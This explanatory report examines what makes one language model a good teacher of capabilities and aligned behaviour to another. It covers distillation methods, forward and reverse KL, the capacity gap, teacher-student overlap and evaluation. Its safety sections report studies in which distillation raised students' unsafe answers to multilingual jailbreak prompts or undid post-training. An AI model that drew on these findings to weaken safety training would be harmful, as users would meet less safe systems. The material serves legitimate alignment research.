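# What makes one AI model a good teacher of aligned behaviour to another

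## What does it mean for one model to teach another?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Training changes these probabilities by adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers it uses to compute them. Developers once took most of their training material from people, but they now take much of it from other models. The *teacher* is the model that supplies examples, probabilities, scores or criticism, and the *student* is the model whose parameters change as a result.

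Using one model to teach another began as a way to make models smaller. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a small network to reproduce the outputs of a much larger one and called the procedure *distillation*. Developers now also use teacher models to pass on *aligned behaviour*, the behaviour designers intend, such as honesty, refusing harmful requests and following written principles, including in situations that training never covered. This report examines whether a well-behaved, capable model makes a good teacher of such behaviour and, if not, which properties of a teacher matter.

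Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, tried to make three small open models better at refusing harmful requests in many languages. They chose OpenAI's o1-mini as the teacher, which gave unsafe answers to only 3.1% of the prompts in MultiJail, a test of 3,150 harmful prompts in ten languages. They then fine-tuned the students (trained them further) on o1-mini's answers to about 28,000 other prompts of the same kind. The share of unsafe answers rose from 5.0% to 21.6% for Google's Gemma-2-2B, from 5.7% to 8.3% for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, and from 12.5% to 13.9% for Meta's Llama-3-8B, though the change for Llama-3-8B was too small to tell from chance across repeated runs.

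The teacher's answers explain part of this. A second model classed about a third of them as "boundary" responses, careful and nuanced replies that discuss the dangerous subject while staying safe. When Zhang and colleagues trained on plain refusals alone, Llama fell to 5.9% and Qwen to 4.0%, both safer than at the start, while Gemma still worsened to 12.0%. So the same teacher made Llama and Qwen more or less safe depending on which of its answers they were trained on. Some of the damage may be unrelated to what o1-mini wrote about harm, since *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that distillation on harmless instructions also made all three of its students easier to attack on most safety tests.

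### Four ways to teach

The o1-mini experiment used the simplest method, in which the teacher writes answers and the student trains to reproduce them. At each position, training raises the probability of the token the teacher wrote, but the student doesn't learn which other tokens the teacher was also likely to write. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) explains that distillation from text alone amounts to ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's words. Often this is the only option, because companies that sell access to a model may hide its token probabilities, as OpenAI did with o1-mini.

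A developer with access to those probabilities can train the student on them directly. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of a photograph of a BMW. A good classifier gives it a tiny chance of being a garbage truck, but one many times larger than its chance of being a carrot. The label "BMW" alone leaves out this information. In an experiment on handwritten digits, they removed every 3 from the student's training material and trained it on the teacher's probabilities for the remaining digits. The missing examples left the student's baseline tendency to answer "3" far too low, but after the researchers raised it, the student recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. This result is about capability, but it suggests that a teacher's probabilities can convey things that none of the examples display.

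A teacher can also score answers that the student writes. The teacher gives each answer a number, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model that gives these scores is called a *reward model*. Each score gives the student very little information. For example, if the student works through a sum and arrives at 21, a low score marks the answer as wrong but doesn't show which step was bad.

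Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares learning from scores to learning chess by being told only who won. It compares learning from examples to watching a grandmaster, whose board positions a beginner will seldom reach. On-policy distillation is meant to avoid both drawbacks. The student writes the text, and the teacher grades each token using the probability it assigns to that token. Training on text the student did not write is called *off-policy*.

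The last channel is criticism, in which a *critic* describes in words what is wrong with an answer. Developers can give the critic a *constitution*, a written statement of the principles the student should follow. A comment can name the error and propose a repair, which a number cannot, but it changes the student's parameters only after someone converts it into one of the other signals. The student might rewrite its answer and train on the revision. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes another method, in which a frozen copy of the student reads the comment and the probabilities it then assigns become the training target. If the student fails to improve, the cause may be a poor critic or a poor conversion.

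### Forward and reverse KL

Training on probabilities requires a measure of mismatch. The usual one is the *KL divergence*, which is zero when two distributions are identical and depends on the direction of comparison. Write *q*(*v*) for the teacher's probability of token *v* at some position in a text, and *p*(*v*) for the student's. Classic distillation minimises the forward KL, averaged over the positions in a fixed body of text:

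$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\|\,p)=\sum_{v} q(v)\,\ln\frac{q(v)}{p(v)}$$

(Textbooks often write this loss as a cross-entropy. Song and Zheng show that the two differ only by a constant, which the student cannot affect.) On-policy distillation usually minimises the reverse KL, averaged over positions in text the student has just written:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_{v} p(v)\,\ln\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

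Take a vocabulary of three tokens, a teacher with probabilities (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and a student with (0.4, 0.4, 0.2).

| Token | Teacher | Student | Forward term | Reverse term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.392 | −0.224 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.4 | −0.139 | 0.277 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | −0.069 | 0.139 |
| Total | | | 0.184 | 0.192 |

The totals, in nats (the unit for natural logarithms), are close because the student's probabilities are only slightly off. If the student instead nearly drops token C, with probabilities (0.78, 0.219, 0.001), the forward KL doubles to 0.367 and the reverse KL falls to 0.100. Swapping the two models, so that the student gives 0.1 to a token the teacher gives 0.001, also swaps the two values. Forward KL therefore penalises a student for missing tokens that are plausible under the teacher, while reverse KL penalises it for producing tokens that are implausible under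 the teacher.

Many implementations skip the full sum and use ln *q* − ln *p* for the one token the student wrote as that token's reward. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Jin, Min and colleagues, 2026) sets out this formula. In the original example, the student gets a reward of +0.56 for writing A and −0.69 for writing B or C. The average reward, weighted by how often the student writes each token, is −0.192, which is the negative of the reverse KL.

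The direction of the KL divergence matters most when the student is too small to copy the teacher exactly. Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues (2023), in *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models*, warned that under forward KL such a student can spread probability onto tokens the teacher would hardly ever write. *MiniLLM* (2023) argued for reverse KL for the same reason. But reverse KL makes the student's output less varied. When Jin and colleagues distilled a mathematics student with reverse KL, several continuations remained likely at 6.8% of the student's tokens, compared with 18.5% of the teacher's.

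Whether the teacher or the student writes the training text is a separate choice from the direction of the KL, although the literature often treats them as one. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) varied both on mathematics problems, with one run per setting. Forward KL widened the student's spread of probabilities and reverse KL narrowed it, whoever had written the text. Having the student write the text also widened the spread, but by two to three times less than the choice of KL direction changed it. None of these experiments measured aligned behaviour, but the narrowing under reverse KL may be a concern there. If a teacher gives a tenth of its probability to a cautious reply, a student trained with reverse KL can stop giving that reply with little increase in its loss.

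### Four properties of a teacher

*Competence* is the teacher's own score on what it is meant to teach, such as accuracy for mathematics or the rate of intended behaviour for refusals. A model can do well on one and badly on the other. Song and Zheng cite work in mathematics in which a teacher's accuracy declined as it had to continue from longer stretches of a student's writing, so testing the teacher alone can overstate its competence at continuing from what a student has written.

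*Consistency* means giving the same supervision for the same or equivalent inputs. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures it by running each task many times. If a model succeeds on a fraction *p* of the runs, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)². A model that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0, so a model can be consistent without being competent. To measure consistency under rewording, the paper divides accuracy on paraphrased tasks by accuracy on the originals. A study of teaching would do better to count changed verdicts, since a teacher could reverse its verdict on many items while its average accuracy stayed the same.

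*Calibration* is how closely a model's stated confidence matches how often it is right. To measure it, Rabanser and colleagues group answers by stated confidence, take the difference between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average those differences, weighting by group size. A teacher that is right 60% of the time and always reports 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help anyone decide which of its labels to trust. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score separately whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong ones.

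*Closeness to the student* depends on both models, so the same teacher can be close to one student and far from another. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) list each model's most likely next tokens at every point in the student's text and compute the share the two lists have in common. *ThinkSafe* (2026) measures the perplexity of safety training data under the student model before training begins. Perplexity is higher when a model assigns a text lower probability. Closeness is one part of *compatibility*, which is whether a particular student can learn from what the teacher provides. Compatibility may explain why some larger teachers did worse at aligning certain students in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026).

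Real teachers differ on all four properties at once. o1-mini was safer than Gemma, but it also came from another company and wrote in another style, so we can't tell from the result in Gemma alone which difference caused the harm. Isolating the cause requires an experiment that varies one property and holds the others constant.

### What counts as success

The simplest measure is the student's final score. It shows users how well the student performs, but it includes what the student could already do without the teacher. A better measure is the gain over the same student trained without the teacher. In *Strong Teacher Not Needed?*, Lu and Liu (2026) compared each student with one trained on the same data in the same order from the same random seed, but without the teacher's signal. Zhang and colleagues instead used the student before fine-tuning as their baseline, which cannot separate the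 effect of o1-mini's answers from the effect of fine-tuning in general.

A third measure is the share of the teacher-student gap recovered. In the form Li and colleagues use, it is

$$\frac{\text{student after}-\text{student before}}{\text{teacher}-\text{student before}}$$

In Hinton and colleagues' digit experiment, a small network made 146 errors when trained alone and 74 when trained on the teacher's probabilities, while the teacher made 67. With the network trained alone as the "before", the student closed 72 errors of the 79-error gap, or 91%. Applied to the refusal experiment, the formula gives +70% for Llama on plain refusals and −100% for Qwen on the full set of answers, which means the gap between Qwen and its teacher doubled. For Gemma on the full set it gives about −870%, mainly because Gemma started only 1.9 points behind o1-mini. The measure is unstable when the gap is small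 and undefined when there is none.

None of these measures tests whether the behaviour holds in situations unlike the training data, which is a large part of what "aligned" means. Lu and Liu test this for capability by scoring students on text from the training source, text from eleven other sources and question-answering benchmarks. A teacher of the same size and training as the student improved scores by 1.0% on the training source, 3.5% on the other sources and 1.5% on the benchmarks, so a test on familiar text alone would have understated its value. Zhang and colleagues could check safety in a similar way because MultiJail includes Swahili and Javanese, which their training prompts did not. In those languages, Llama became slightly safer, while Qwen became more fluent and gave more unsafe answers.

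### Why aligned behaviour is harder to score

A program can check the answer to a sum, but deciding whether a reply about a dangerous subject is what the designers intended takes judgement. With thousands of replies to grade, the judge is usually another model. Van Duijn and colleagues caution that a trustworthy judge may not exist for open-ended text. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the judge and compared its verdicts with people's on 300 responses. GPT-4o labelled 150 of them unsafe, while people labelled 136 unsafe. That difference, almost five percentage points, is larger than the rise in unsafe answers they measured in Qwen or Llama after training on the full set of o1-mini's answers. The judge's bias would mostly cancel out if it were the same before and after training, but it might not if it depends on style, because fine-tuning on another model's answers changes style.

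A single safety score can also improve for bad reasons. A student would score perfectly on MultiJail if it refused every request, including harmless ones, or if it wrote only gibberish. Zhang and colleagues counted irrelevant or unnatural replies separately, as invalid. This count showed that when Llama gave significantly fewer safe answers over repeated runs, it was giving more invalid replies rather than more unsafe ones.

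An average score can hide rare failures. Rabanser and colleagues, who study operational reliability and not value alignment, leave their narrow measure of safety out of their overall score for this reason. An agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1% would look excellent on average. A test may miss rarer failures entirely. If a student misbehaves on one prompt in 10,000, a test the size of MultiJail has about a 73% chance of finding nothing.

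## Does a more capable teacher produce a better student?

Developers usually choose a teacher by its competence. Choosing the model with the highest score works up to a point, but in many experiments the student got worse as its teacher got better. Researchers call this finding the *capacity gap*, and they use the same name for the difference in size or ability between teacher and student that causes it. Almost all the evidence comes from capability tests, such as recognising images, predicting text and answering exam questions.

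### From image classifiers to language models

In *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, Cho and Hariharan (2019) kept the student fixed and varied the teacher. They trained the student, a small image classifier called ResNet18, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

| Teacher | Student's error | Change from no teacher | Teacher's own error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.24% | | |
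| ResNet18 | 30.57% | +0.33 points | 30.24% |
| ResNet34 | 30.79% | +0.55 points | 26.70% |
| ResNet50 | 30.95% | +0.71 points | 23.85% |

The student was less accurate with any of the three teachers than with none, and the most accurate teacher lowered its accuracy the most. The student's accuracy varied by only 0.38 percentage points between teachers, but Cho and Hariharan found a similar pattern on CIFAR10, a set of much smaller images, where they ran each pairing five times. There, the student's accuracy rose and then fell as the teacher grew.

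Around the same time, Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed a remedy called the *teacher assistant*, a model of intermediate size that learns from the large teacher and then teaches the student, so that neither learns from a model much larger than itself. Cho and Hariharan tried the same idea on CIFAR10 and got almost exactly the same result as when the large network taught the student directly.

A larger teacher can help one student and hurt a smaller one. In *Lifting the Curse of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) distilled two versions of BERT, an early Google language model, and scored the students on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. The larger BERT scores 88.3 and the smaller one 86.7. Moving to the larger teacher raised a six-layer student from 84.5 to 85.1, but lowered a four-layer student from 83.4 to 83.2 and a three-layer student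 from 82.5 to 82.0. The four-layer student reached 84.0 with a teacher assistant, a mid-sized model that learns from the teacher and then teaches the student. These changes in the students' scores are all under a point.

In *Towards the Law of Capacity Gap in Distilling Language Models*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023) proposed that the best teacher has about 2.5 times as many parameters as the student. They derived this rule from two families of models with up to 2.8 billion parameters (2.8B), then tried it on a 3B student. The student scored 22.5 on DROP, a reading test, when taught by a 7B version of Meta's Llama 2, but only 18.9 when taught by the 13B version, although the 13B model is much better at DROP itself.

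The rule has a serious confound. Zhang, Li and colleagues made each student by pruning its teacher, or deleting the parts that contribute least. To reach a given size, they had to delete more of a large teacher than of a small one, so a large teacher's student also started out more damaged. Deleting about 60% of the teacher worked best throughout, which makes the teacher 2.5 times the student's size. The rule may therefore describe how much of a network one can safely delete as much as it describes teaching.

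The capacity gap persists in newer models. In *When Better Teachers Don't Make Better Students*, Tuchinda, Pengpun and colleagues (2026) distilled five image encoders into four small image encoders, which convert pictures into a form that a language model can use. Stronger teachers did not consistently improve results when the student encoders were used to answer questions about pictures.

### Why a better teacher can teach worse

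Cho and Hariharan thought that the student was too small to represent what the larger teacher had learned. As the teacher grew, the share of test images on which one of their students disagreed with it rose from 6.3% to 7.0%. But on the training images, the disagreement stayed between 1.7% and 1.9%, with no trend. If the student had been too small, disagreement should have risen on the training images too, so the rise on the test images is weaker evidence for their explanation than it first appears.

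A clearer case comes from particle physics. In *How Far Can Foundation Models Be Distilled for Efficient Jet Tagging?*, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar (2026) distilled classifiers of particle collisions into smaller and smaller students. A Transformer (the standard design for language models) with about 1,000 parameters gained nothing from any of three teachers. With the strongest teacher, its probabilities were no closer to the teacher's than if it had trained alone. A student of another design, with about 2,000 parameters, improved with every teacher, so the limit depends on more than the number of parameters.

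Another explanation is that a very accurate teacher becomes overconfident. If it gives nearly all its probability to one answer, the student learns little more than it would from the label alone. Cho and Hariharan tested this by softening the teacher's probabilities, which spreads them more evenly over the possible answers. The larger teachers still produced worse students, so overconfidence can't be the main cause in their experiments.

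Poor optimisation may also be a cause, with training failing to reach a good solution that exists. On ImageNet, the teacher's signal helped early in training and hurt later. When Cho and Hariharan stopped using the teacher partway through training and finished on the labels alone, the student's error with the ResNet34 teacher fell from 30.79% to 29.16%, lower than with no teacher. But larger teachers still produced slightly worse students, with errors of 29.01%, 29.16% and 29.35% from the smallest teacher to the largest. Poor optimisation explains why distillation failed on ImageNet, but not why better teachers produced worse students.

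Stopping the *teacher's* training early also helped. *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* (2019) compared versions of one network trained for between 40 and 200 passes through its data, and the version stopped at 80 passes produced the best student. The versions trained for longer had not begun to overfit, so they were not simply worse classifiers. *Knowledge Distillation in Wide Neural Networks* (2020) suggests that this happens because networks learn the broad shape of a function before its fine detail, so a teacher stopped early presents a simplified version that may be easier to learn. All these versions of the teacher are the same size, so what a teacher has learned can hinder the student independently of the teacher's size.

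### Where the curve turns

Zhang, Yang and colleagues describe the trade-off as a limit on how much worse the student can be than a perfect model:

$$\text{student's excess error}\;\le\;\epsilon_{\text{teacher}}+\epsilon_{\text{gap}}+\text{error from limited data}$$

A more capable teacher makes the first term smaller and the second larger. This is only an upper limit, so a turning point is possible but not proven.

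Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured the trade-off during pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Their models ranged from 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters, and the students trained only on the teacher's probabilities. They scored each model by its loss on unseen text, which is lower when the model gives the actual next token a higher probability. The student's loss *L<sub>S</sub>* fitted this formula to within about 1%:

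$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{d_1\tilde L_S}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{a}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{b}}\right)^{g}$$

Here *L<sub>T</sub>* is the teacher's loss, *N<sub>S</sub>* the student's number of parameters and *D<sub>S</sub>* the number of tokens it trains on. L̃<sub>S</sub> is the loss the student would have reached without a teacher, and the remaining letters are positive constants fitted to the data. The last bracket, which we can call *K*, shrinks as the student gets larger or trains for longer. The middle bracket matters little when the teacher is far ahead of the student, and the formula then reduces to

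$$L_S\approx L_T+\frac{K}{L_T^{c_0}}$$

A better teacher lowers the first term but raises the second. Setting the derivative to zero shows that student loss is lowest when *L<sub>T</sub>* = (*c*<sub>0</sub>*K*)<sup>1/(*c*<sub>0</sub>+1)</sup>. The table below illustrates the shape of the curve with invented values (*c*<sub>0</sub> = 2, with *K* = 8 for a weaker student and *K* = 4 for a stronger one).

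| Teacher's loss | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker student's loss | 3.89 | 3.78 | 4.00 | 5.06 |
| Stronger student's loss | 3.44 | 3.14 | 3.00 | 3.28 |

The weaker student does best with a teacher whose loss is about 2.5, while the stronger one can make use of a teacher with a loss of 2.0. In the full formula, the regime changes when *L<sub>T</sub>*/L̃<sub>S</sub> reaches the constant *d*<sub>1</sub>, so the change depends on how well the teacher has learned compared with how well the student could learn alone.

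The formula accounts for the teacher's size and training time only through the teacher's loss, so a small teacher trained for a very long time should be just as hard to learn from as a large one with the same loss. The 2.5-times rule is then a special case that holds when every teacher's training grows in step with its size. Because the formula's second term is always positive, it can't describe students that beat their teachers, though Busbridge and colleagues observed some. They also found that, given enough text, a student trained without a teacher always catches up with one trained with a teacher.

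### Twenty-four teachers for one student

Lu and Liu tested whether the teacher's loss really is all that matters. They pretrained teachers of four sizes on six amounts of text, making 24 in all, and paired each with a 1.7B student trained on 50 billion tokens (50B). The student minimised a mixture of two losses:

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{teacher}}$$

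The first term is the ordinary loss on the actual next token and the second is the forward KL from the teacher. Lu and Liu tried six values of the mixing weight α for each teacher and kept the best. The table gives the relative gain over the same student trained without a teacher, averaged across 15 question-answering benchmarks.

| Teacher's training text | 0.7B teacher | 1.7B teacher | 3.8B teacher | 8.0B teacher |
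|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10B tokens | −0.5% | −0.4% | −0.8% | 0.9% |
| 30B tokens | 1.3% | 1.4% | 2.6% | 4.3% |
| 50B tokens | 0.7% | 1.5% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| 80B tokens | 0.9% | 1.8% | 3.6% | 3.9% |
| 100B tokens | 0.7% | 1.9% | 3.3% | 3.2% |
| 300B tokens | 1.5% | 4.3% | 3.5% | 2.8% |

In most rows of the table, a stronger teacher gives a larger gain. In the last row the order reverses, and the teacher of the student's own size gives a larger gain than models two and five times larger. The 8.0B teacher was most useful after only 30B tokens, although it kept improving at its own task up to 300B. This resembles the result for the early-stopped image classifiers.

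The evidence for the reversal is weaker than the evidence for the levelling off. The student's average accuracy without a teacher was 40.1%, so even the best gain is less than two percentage points. Lu and Liu also chose the best α separately for each type of test, using the results of that test. With a single α per teacher, the gains in the last row become 3.2%, 2.8% and 2.8% for the three larger teachers. Chance also affects the scores, since two 3.8B models that differed only in their random seed scored 42.9% and 42.2%. That relative difference of 1.7% is larger than the gap between the gains from the 1.7B and 8.0B teachers.

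In a further check, the student itself trained on 300B tokens, with α fixed at 0.2. The gain was now 1.0% with the 1.7B teacher, 3.4% with the 3.8B teacher and 3.1% with the 8.0B teacher. The same-size teacher lost its lead, as expected from Busbridge and colleagues' formula, in which a better-trained student can use a better teacher.

The 1.3% gain from the 0.7B teacher trained on 30B tokens should also be treated with caution, because that teacher made the student slightly worse at predicting text. A teacher of the same size trained on 300B tokens improved the student's predictions on text from other sources by 4.4%, which is firmer evidence that a smaller teacher can help. The benefit depends on how much weight the teacher is given. When the student learned only from the 0.7B teacher trained on 30B tokens (α = 1), its benchmark scores fell by 4.5%, whereas strong teachers could be given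 a weight of 0.8 or more.

To find out where the gains come from, Lu and Liu sorted tokens by whether the teacher, the student trained alone, or both ranked the correct token in their top ten. Distillation improved the student's predictions by 30–40% where only the teacher did, and made them 55–65% worse where only the student did. Selection probably explains part of both effects, since any retrained model would tend to do worse on tokens picked because the original got them right. But the counts help to explain why a teacher's competence matters. The 8.0B teacher had the correct token in its top ten, and the student did not, in 4.9% of cases, compared with 2.3% for the smallest teacher.

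They also suggest why a teacher can help even when it is no larger or better trained than its student. Two models trained from different random seeds get different tokens right, so each can learn from the other. Same-size teachers improved benchmark scores at all four student sizes, by 1.3% for the 0.7B student and up to 3.1% for the 8.0B one. Repeating the process is less reliable. Cho and Hariharan put image classifiers through five generations of same-size teaching, which reduced one network's error from 6.4% to 6.1% but raised a much smaller network's from 12.6% to 13.5%. In another test, a teacher became more accurate after five generations but did not teach better.

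The claim that only the teacher's loss matters held for text from the training source, where, at high α, the student's gain followed the teacher's loss almost regardless of the teacher's size. On text from other sources, smaller teachers produced larger gains than bigger ones with the same loss, perhaps because the smaller teachers had seen more text to reach that loss. Text from other sources is the closer comparison for aligned behaviour, and the teacher's loss predicted the student's gain less well there.

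### The stage of training

*Ministral 3* (Liu, Khandelwal and colleagues, 2026) describes how Mistral AI chose teachers for a family of small models. The company compared two teachers for pretraining its 14B model: the 24B Mistral Small 3.1 and the larger and more capable Mistral Medium 3. The student did better on a range of benchmarks with the smaller teacher. But in post-training, which turns a text predictor into an assistant, students did better with the more capable teacher.

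The pretraining result has the same confound as the 2.5-times rule. Mistral made the student by pruning Mistral Small, so the student began as a smaller copy of one of the two teachers being compared. It may have learned better from that teacher more because the two were similar than because the other teacher was too capable. By post-training, the student had also become much more capable, which would let it learn from a stronger teacher, according to Busbridge and colleagues. *Ministral 3* doesn't separate these explanations.

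Mistral also compared different versions of the same teacher. During pretraining, a 3B student learned more mathematics and coding from a post-trained Mistral Small than from the version that had only been pretrained, but hardly any more factual knowledge. During post-training, Mistral compared a version of Mistral Medium 3 that had only been fine-tuned on example answers with one that had also undergone preference tuning, which trains a model towards the answers people prefer. The preference-tuned version was always a much better teacher, and its students kept their advantage after their own preference tuning.

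This comparison is the closest to aligned behaviour. The two versions of the teacher are the same size and differ in how they learned to answer, so the capacity gap in its simple form doesn't apply. But the paper gives no figures for the result, and answers that people prefer are not necessarily honest or safe.

### Where stronger teachers win

Kajitsuka, Honda and Takase (2026), in *Revisiting the Capacity Gap in Chain-of-Thought Distillation from a Practical Perspective*, questioned how much the capacity gap matters to someone who wants a better small model. *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners* (2025) had reported a capacity gap in mathematics for students trained on a teacher's written, step-by-step reasoning. Kajitsuka and colleagues repeated its experiments and added the students' scores from before distillation. In most cases, distillation had made the student worse,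 so the original comparison largely measured which teacher harmed the student less.

The earlier study also kept only the problems that both teachers solved. This allows a fair comparison of the quality of their reasoning, but excludes problems that only the better teacher can solve. Kajitsuka and colleagues instead used every example each teacher got right, and chose 15 reasoning tasks on which the teachers outscored the students by at least 30 percentage points on average.

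The capacity gap remained. With a 14B and a 72B teacher, distillation reliably helped on 11 tasks, and on eight of those the smallest students still did better with the weaker teacher. With two 32B teachers, one writing short reasoning and the other long, the same pattern appeared on only two of ten tasks. The evidence for the stronger teacher comes mainly from two tasks where the teachers' own accuracy differed widely. On those tasks, the stronger teacher's students were better or about as good at every size.

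The more capable teacher's advantage came mostly from supplying 1.3 to 1.8 times as many correct examples. When Kajitsuka and colleagues gave both teachers' students the same number, the advantage largely disappeared. They ran most pairings once, on about 100 test questions per task, so a score near 50% has a standard error of five points. Still, the result suggests that a more capable teacher helps by getting more answers right, since someone with an answer key can keep those and discard the rest.

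The particle-physics study found a much more consistent benefit. Its classifiers decide whether a jet, a spray of particles from a collision, came from a top quark. Agarwal, Khare and Kumar paired each of six teachers with each of five students of about 200,000 parameters, using the same settings throughout, and all 30 resulting students improved. They set each classifier to catch half of the top-quark jets and counted how many other jets it rejected for each one it let through. The average gain on this measure was 9% with the weakest teacher and rose to 40% with the strongest. Even the weakest teacher improved students that already outperformed it.

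One likely reason the curve never turned is that the teachers became stronger without becoming much larger. The weakest and the strongest had the same design and 2.1 million parameters each, but the strongest had been pretrained on a separate collection of 100 million simulated jets. Cho and Hariharan, by contrast, improved their teachers by making them larger. To check that pretraining itself wasn't the cause, Agarwal, Khare and Kumar combined three teachers that had not been pretrained into one that matched a pretrained teacher's score. Its students did about as well as the pretrained teacher's.

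In all 30 teacher-student pairs, the student repeated more of its teacher's mistakes than it did when trained alone. Scores still rose because teaching removed more mistakes than it added.

### When to trust the teacher's score

The teacher's score is a good guide to choosing a teacher when the candidates are of similar size, or when their scores are far apart and someone can filter out the wrong answers. It also works among weak teachers, where nearly every improvement helped the student in Lu and Liu's experiment. It becomes unreliable once the teacher is far ahead of what the student could reach alone, which happens sooner if the student is small or has had little training. Beyond that point, further gains in the teacher usually don't improve the student. Clear harm to the student is less common, and most of the measured drops are small.

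Aligned behaviour has no answer key for filtering replies, so a developer who can't tell good replies from bad ones loses the main advantage that Kajitsuka and colleagues found in a stronger teacher.

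## How similar should the teacher be to the student?

Experiments on the capacity gap often change a teacher's training and style along with its size, so we can't tell from them which of these harms the student. Two models needn't be the same size to respond to a student's text in nearly the same way, and they can respond very differently even when they are. Researchers have studied such differences mainly in on-policy distillation, where the teacher scores text that the student writes. The experiments below all used reasoning tasks, mostly competition mathematics and programming, and none measured aligned behaviour.

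### Measuring overlap

The most common measure of similarity is the *overlap ratio*, which compares the two models' lists of likely next tokens. If *S<sub>t</sub>* and *T<sub>t</sub>* are the student's and the teacher's *k* most likely tokens at position *t* of a text the student has written, the ratio over *n* positions is

$$\text{overlap}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\frac{|S_t\cap T_t|}{k}$$

Suppose *k* is 4 and the student has written "3x = 12, so". The student's four most likely next tokens are "x", "we", "the" and "dividing", and the teacher's are "x", "we", "dividing" and "divide". They share three of the four, so the overlap at this position is 0.75. If they share only two at the next position, the overlap ratio for the two positions is the average of 0.75 and 0.5, which is 0.625.

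The ratio ignores how much probability each token gets. If the student gives four tokens probabilities of 0.90, 0.05, 0.03 and 0.02, and the teacher gives the same four 0.05, 0.90, 0.03 and 0.02, the overlap is 100%, even though the two models would usually choose different tokens. *Proximity over Strength in On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, 2026) uses a stricter measure, which adds up the smaller of the two probabilities for each token. In this example, the total is 0.15.

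### Closeness and something new to learn

Li and colleagues tested whether closeness matters by training the same student separately with two teachers of the same size. The student was Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B-Base, a *base model*, meaning one that has been pretrained but not post-trained. One teacher was the post-trained Qwen3-4B with its long "thinking" mode switched off. Li and colleagues made the other by training Qwen3-4B-Base with reinforcement learning on mathematics problems. The two teachers scored broadly similarly on three mathematics competitions, but the second overlapped more with the student at the start, and its student ended up more accurate. The difference in accuracy persisted even after the two overlap ratios had converged.

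Unlike the other teacher, the better one had also practised on the problems later used for distillation, because its reinforcement learning used the same collection. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues found that this teacher's students learned more from those problems than from a different collection. Practice may therefore explain some of the result.

The same researchers tracked the overlap ratio during training. The student was R1-Distill-1.5B, a small model that DeepSeek had trained on the written reasoning of its much larger R1. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was the same small model after further reinforcement learning. Training with this teacher raised overlap from about 72% to 91% and closed more than 80% of the gap between the two models. With R1-Distill-7B, a slightly stronger teacher, neither overlap nor accuracy improved.

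Distillation trains for something close to overlap, so a rising overlap is better evidence that training is working than of why it works. In a more informative test, training only on the tokens that appeared on both lists worked about as well as training on the student's whole list, while training only on tokens that appeared on just one list worked much less well. The shared tokens carried 97–99% of each model's probability, so on-policy distillation seems mostly to shift probability among tokens that are already likely under both models.

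*One Student, Many Teachers* (2026) reports that a moderate initial overlap between teacher and student gave the best students on science and tool-use tasks, and that growth in overlap predicted how much a student gained. Li and colleagues propose a second condition, that the teacher must offer something the student has not already met in training, which would make a teacher identical to its student useless. They compared ordinary 4B and 7B teachers with versions given further reinforcement learning. Students gained little from the ordinary teachers, whose training resembled their own, and much more from the others. Students of the further-trained teachers also closed a larger share of the gap to their teacher, so the benefit was more than proportional to the teacher's higher score. But Li and colleagues have no independent measure of "new knowledge" and infer that a teacher had some from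 the student's improvement.

### The stronger teacher that undid training

Li and colleagues then reversed the JustRL experiment. They used JustRL-1.5B as the student and distilled it from R1-Distill-1.5B, the model it had been before reinforcement learning. The student lost almost exactly what reinforcement learning had added. When they repeated the test with R1-Distill-7B as the teacher, the student's accuracy fell to the same level along nearly the same path, even though this teacher scores slightly higher than JustRL-1.5B.

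On-policy distillation rewards a token for being likely under the teacher, whether or not it leads to a right answer. Li and colleagues infer that the 1.5B and 7B models assign similar probabilities to this student's text, even though the 7B model solves more problems when it writes the solutions itself. If post-training had made a student more honest or more careful, distillation from a teacher without those traits could presumably remove them too, though the experiment did not test this.

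Wei, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Compatibility Matters*, describe the situation mathematically. Let *J* be a model's average reward on a task, with *J*\* for an ideal model. The student's shortfall then splits into two parts:

$$J^*-J_{\text{student}}=\left(J^*-J_{\text{teacher}}\right)+\left(J_{\text{teacher}}-J_{\text{student}}\right)$$

Distillation pulls the student towards the teacher. In a simplified model with two equally confident teachers, Wei and colleagues proved that the one whose internal representations are closer to the student's produces larger initial updates and therefore faster learning. The teacher's reward doesn't appear explicitly in those updates, so a teacher with poor aims would pull the student as strongly as an equally close teacher with good ones. Sharing a base model may also bring further risks.

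### The best performer taught worst

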